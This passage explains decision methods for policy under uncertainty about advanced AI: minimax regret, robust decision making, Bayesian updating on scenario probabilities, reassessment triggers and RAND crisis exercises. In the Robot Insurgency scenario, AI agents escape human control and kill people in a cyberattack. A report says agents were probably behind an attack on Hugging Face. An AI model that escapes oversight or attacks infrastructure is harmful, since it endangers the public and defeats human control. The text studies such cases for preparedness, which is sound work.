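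**Minimax regret** chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's score in a scenario and the highest score that any policy gets there. Preparing wins because it is never more than 0.10 below the best. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to 100 candidate climate policies in 100 possible states of the world. It also minimises average regret, which ranks the policies in the same order as expected value with equal probabilities for all the states. Using average regret therefore doesn't avoid probabilities.

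Minimax regret can also involve a hidden belief. In the voting example, it leads to the same choice as believing that the new policy's benefit lies halfway between the lowest and highest possible values. The result also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose someone adds a subsidy for rapid AI adoption, which scores 0.95 under slow diffusion, 0.2 in the sudden case and no better than the other policies elsewhere. The subsidy's largest regret is 0.40, too high for it to be chosen. But adding it raises the largest regret of preparing to 0.30 and of carrying on to 0.25, so carrying on becomes the minimax regret choice.

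**Robust decision making** is a method for *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts can't agree on the model or the probabilities. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems as complex as climate change. Analysts instead test a proposed policy against many futures to find the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy, often by adding signposts for when to change course, and test it again.

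In the table, preparing has a higher expected value than carrying on if the probability of the sudden case exceeds the probability of the slowed case plus half the probability of slow diffusion. With the original figures, that threshold is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. Two ministers who disagree on the exact probability of the sudden case may still agree that it is above 0.25, which is enough to choose between these two policies.

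*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this method for AI. It warns that plans that depend on one view of the future lead either to gridlock, when people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence, when the future turns out differently. It argues that AI companies' safety policies control the companies' own releases well but adapt poorly to events elsewhere.

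*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, is one attempt at a robust policy. It advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race for AGI or restrict progress. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep options open. These measures would help in a contest between states, but would help less if a company's own AI escaped its control within weeks.

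The method still requires people to choose the futures and decide what counts as failure. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", so a policy that passes every test can still fail in a future that nobody listed.

Policymakers often look for "no-regrets" actions, as they did at a meeting on AGI that included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). In practice the term means actions cheap enough to be worth taking even if they aren't the best choice in every scenario. Actions that meet the literal definition, by being best in every scenario, are rare. Sarma and colleagues suggest technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They say strict near-term safety rules make sense only if advanced AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs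 makes sense only if it isn't.

One argument for planning for the early arrival of advanced AI is that too little preparation by governments does more harm than too much. This argument has some force, since inspectors hired too early would still be useful later. But badly designed rules can protect large companies from new competitors and discourage research, a loss that nobody will measure. Taken to extremes, the argument would also justify almost any spending on safety.

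### How a ranking goes wrong

Analysts often mistakenly count gradualness twice. The sudden case scores 0.4 for preservation partly because courts and legislatures would have no time to respond. If an analyst takes off another 0.2 for suddenness, the loss rises to 0.8, and double counting alone raises the sudden case from 0.12 to 0.16, level with continuous growth. An analyst who values slow change for its own sake can score it separately, so that readers can remove that score.

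People can also easily treat the most likely scenario as acceptable, because they tend to plan around what they expect. Continuous but fast growth is the most likely scenario, but in the example it still destroys 0.4 of what people wanted to keep. Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on futures that seem both comfortable and probable.

The example also assumed that policy doesn't affect the probabilities, which is hardly ever true. Suppose hiring inspectors makes an agreement between governments easier to verify, which raises the probability of a deliberately slowed transition from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the probabilities of the sudden and continuous cases by 0.1 each. The expected value of preparing rises from 0.605 to 0.635, so preparing now ranks above carrying on. Emergency powers could have the opposite effect if rival countries saw them as a plan to seize the leading laboratories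 and hurried to catch up. The analyst therefore needs a separate set of scenario probabilities for each policy.

Forecasts can also change the probabilities, an effect called *reflexivity*. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chipmakers then used it to plan their research, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts work similarly, because predictions of early arrival attract money and staff, and predictions of late arrival can make people complacent.

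A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose that experts publish a probability *p* for a sudden transition. If the warning makes governments careful, the true probability might be 0.3 − 0.5*p*. If it makes them race, the true probability might be 0.1 + 0.5*p*. A published figure of 0.2 is correct in both cases. A published figure of 0.4 is wrong in both, because the true probability falls to 0.1 if governments are careful and rises to 0.3 if they race. Forecasters can reduce the problem by saying which response they assumed.

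### Rehearsing the scenarios

Anyone who ranks the scenarios on paper assumes that people will know which one they are in. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test what officials would do when they don't know. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. He counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, while RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* gives the total as hundreds.

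*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the design of the exercise. Between ten and sixteen people meet for two hours, usually playing senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players receive a briefing and discuss what to recommend to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record which judgements the advice depended on, and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

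In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when investigators trace the attack to AI agents that have escaped human control. RAND ran the scenario four times. The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed, and the United States could hardly pursue both at once. If China had attacked, they favoured a forceful response to stop it from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread.

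These findings affect the ranking in two ways. A fast way to identify an attacker becomes more valuable, because without it a government could choose a policy suited to a different scenario. Identification can be difficult, as OpenAI needed a week after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Some responses also made sense regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

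Other scenarios turned on other judgements.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What the advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | Who was responsible |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, then an American company claims to have AGI | Whether the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, and how much time is left |
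| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Whether AI transforms biological threats or only adds to them |

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Both groups had read the same briefing, so better intelligence about the Chinese programme might not have resolved their disagreement. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the 119 participants gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

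The exercises don't show how likely any of these crises is, because the designers decided what would happen. The players varied a great deal. In one run of Robot Insurgency, eleven of the twelve players were analysts, nine of them junior, while in another run all the players were current or former officials. The question of blame still came up in all four, which is some evidence that it didn't depend on who was playing.

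A larger limitation is that the format depends on a crisis with a day after, which slow diffusion and gradual disempowerment don't have. A government that learned only from these exercises would prepare for sudden events and overlook a loss of influence that took twenty years.

*Backcasting* means starting with a future that people want and working backwards to how it came about. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in June 2024 at which twelve participants considered two flourishing societies in 2045. In one, AI supports local production and direct democracy. In the other, people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them. The participants had to say which actions between 2025 and 2030 had made these societies possible, and they studied earlier technologies such as electricity to keep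 their answers realistic. The organisers concluded that future participants should write the scenarios themselves.

A useful test for whichever scenario ranks first on preservation is whether well-informed people can describe a believable route to it. If a dozen of them can't do so for the deliberately slowed transition, its mark of 0.8 is of little use to a government.

### Setting triggers in advance

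People can explain almost any event after it happens, so an analyst should write down beforehand which observations would change the ranking. A good observation is much more probable in one scenario than in the others. Another benchmark record doesn't qualify, because everyone except those who expect progress to stall already predicts it.

| Observation | What it would favour | Who could see it |
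|---|---|---|
| One company's research speeds up several-fold and its rivals' does not | Sudden | Mostly the company |
| Several companies speed up together, and world output grows by 10 per cent a year | Continuous but fast | Everyone, in the case of output |
| AI improves for years, but most organisations hardly change how they work | Slow diffusion | Everyone |
| At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development | Deliberately slowed | Everyone |
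| AI raises American unemployment by 5 percentage points | Anything but slow diffusion | Everyone, though economists would argue about the cause |

The last two thresholds come from the Centre for Future Generations. Sarma and colleagues propose a reassessment if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research, or if they can complete several-week software projects on their own. The 50 per cent threshold is a more useful trigger than the Centre's definition of a discontinuous takeoff (from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month), because there would be nothing left to decide by the time anyone had confirmed such a takeoff.

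Both triggers need work before anyone can use them. METR's current tasks are too short to show when AI has passed the several-week mark. On Anthropic's index, AI was about halfway to the 50 per cent mark in August, but another company might count the same work differently. A usable trigger needs a defined measure, a person to check it, a schedule for checking, and a plan for what happens next.

Indicators also become less useful as AI improves. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath among the tests on which leading models still performed well below experts. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

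Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment but advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

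That is a good argument against fixed responses to most indicators. It is weaker for dangers that could develop within days, because a committee may take too long to agree on what a warning means. A compromise is to fix a temporary response in advance, such as a one-week halt to the affected training run, and let named officials cancel it if they give their reasons.

Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells them, and base help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. Preparation for that help still needs to start early, because legislatures can take years to set up retraining and stronger unemployment insurance.

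### Working through an update

Suppose outside inspectors report that one company's research has become several times faster in six months while its rivals' research has not. The analyst had judged beforehand that such a report was three times as likely in the sudden case as in each of the other three. The sudden case began with a probability of 0.2, so its odds were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 0.43.

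| Scenario | Before | After | Probability × loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Continuous but fast | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Slow diffusion | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Deliberately slowed | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The sudden case is now both the most likely and the one that most needs attention. The order by preservation hasn't changed, because the report contained no new information about what each scenario would preserve. The best policy is now preparing, with an expected value of 0.575, followed by the emergency powers at 0.571. Carrying on has dropped from first place to last, at 0.55.

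An analyst should count each piece of evidence only once. Three newspaper reports of the same inspection are one piece of evidence, and multiplying the odds by three a second time would wrongly raise the probability to 0.69.

An analyst who would raise the estimate after seeing the sign must lower it after looking and not finding it. Suppose the probability that the research speeds up in this way within the year is 60 per cent in the sudden case and 20 per cent in the others. If inspectors with full access see no such change, the probability of the sudden case falls from 0.20 to 0.11. But if outsiders would learn of the change only one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers it only to 0.19, so silence from a secretive company is very weak evidence that nothing is happening.

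Much of the evidence that best separates the sudden case from the continuous one is secret. Outsiders can follow chip purchases, new data centres, prices, employment and laws. They usually can't see what unreleased models can do, how far one laboratory is ahead of the next, how much of the research AI performs, or how often an AI system has broken its restrictions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share internal productivity figures and records of code changes with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. They expect this to require an industry agreement or government help, because a company may hesitate to go first for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation.

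They also think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Each review should cover the list of scenarios as well as their probabilities, because Bayes' rule can only move probability among futures already on the list. For example, none of the four scenarios fits rapid progress inside AI companies alongside a barely changing economy, so an analyst who saw that would have to add a fifth before updating the probabilities.
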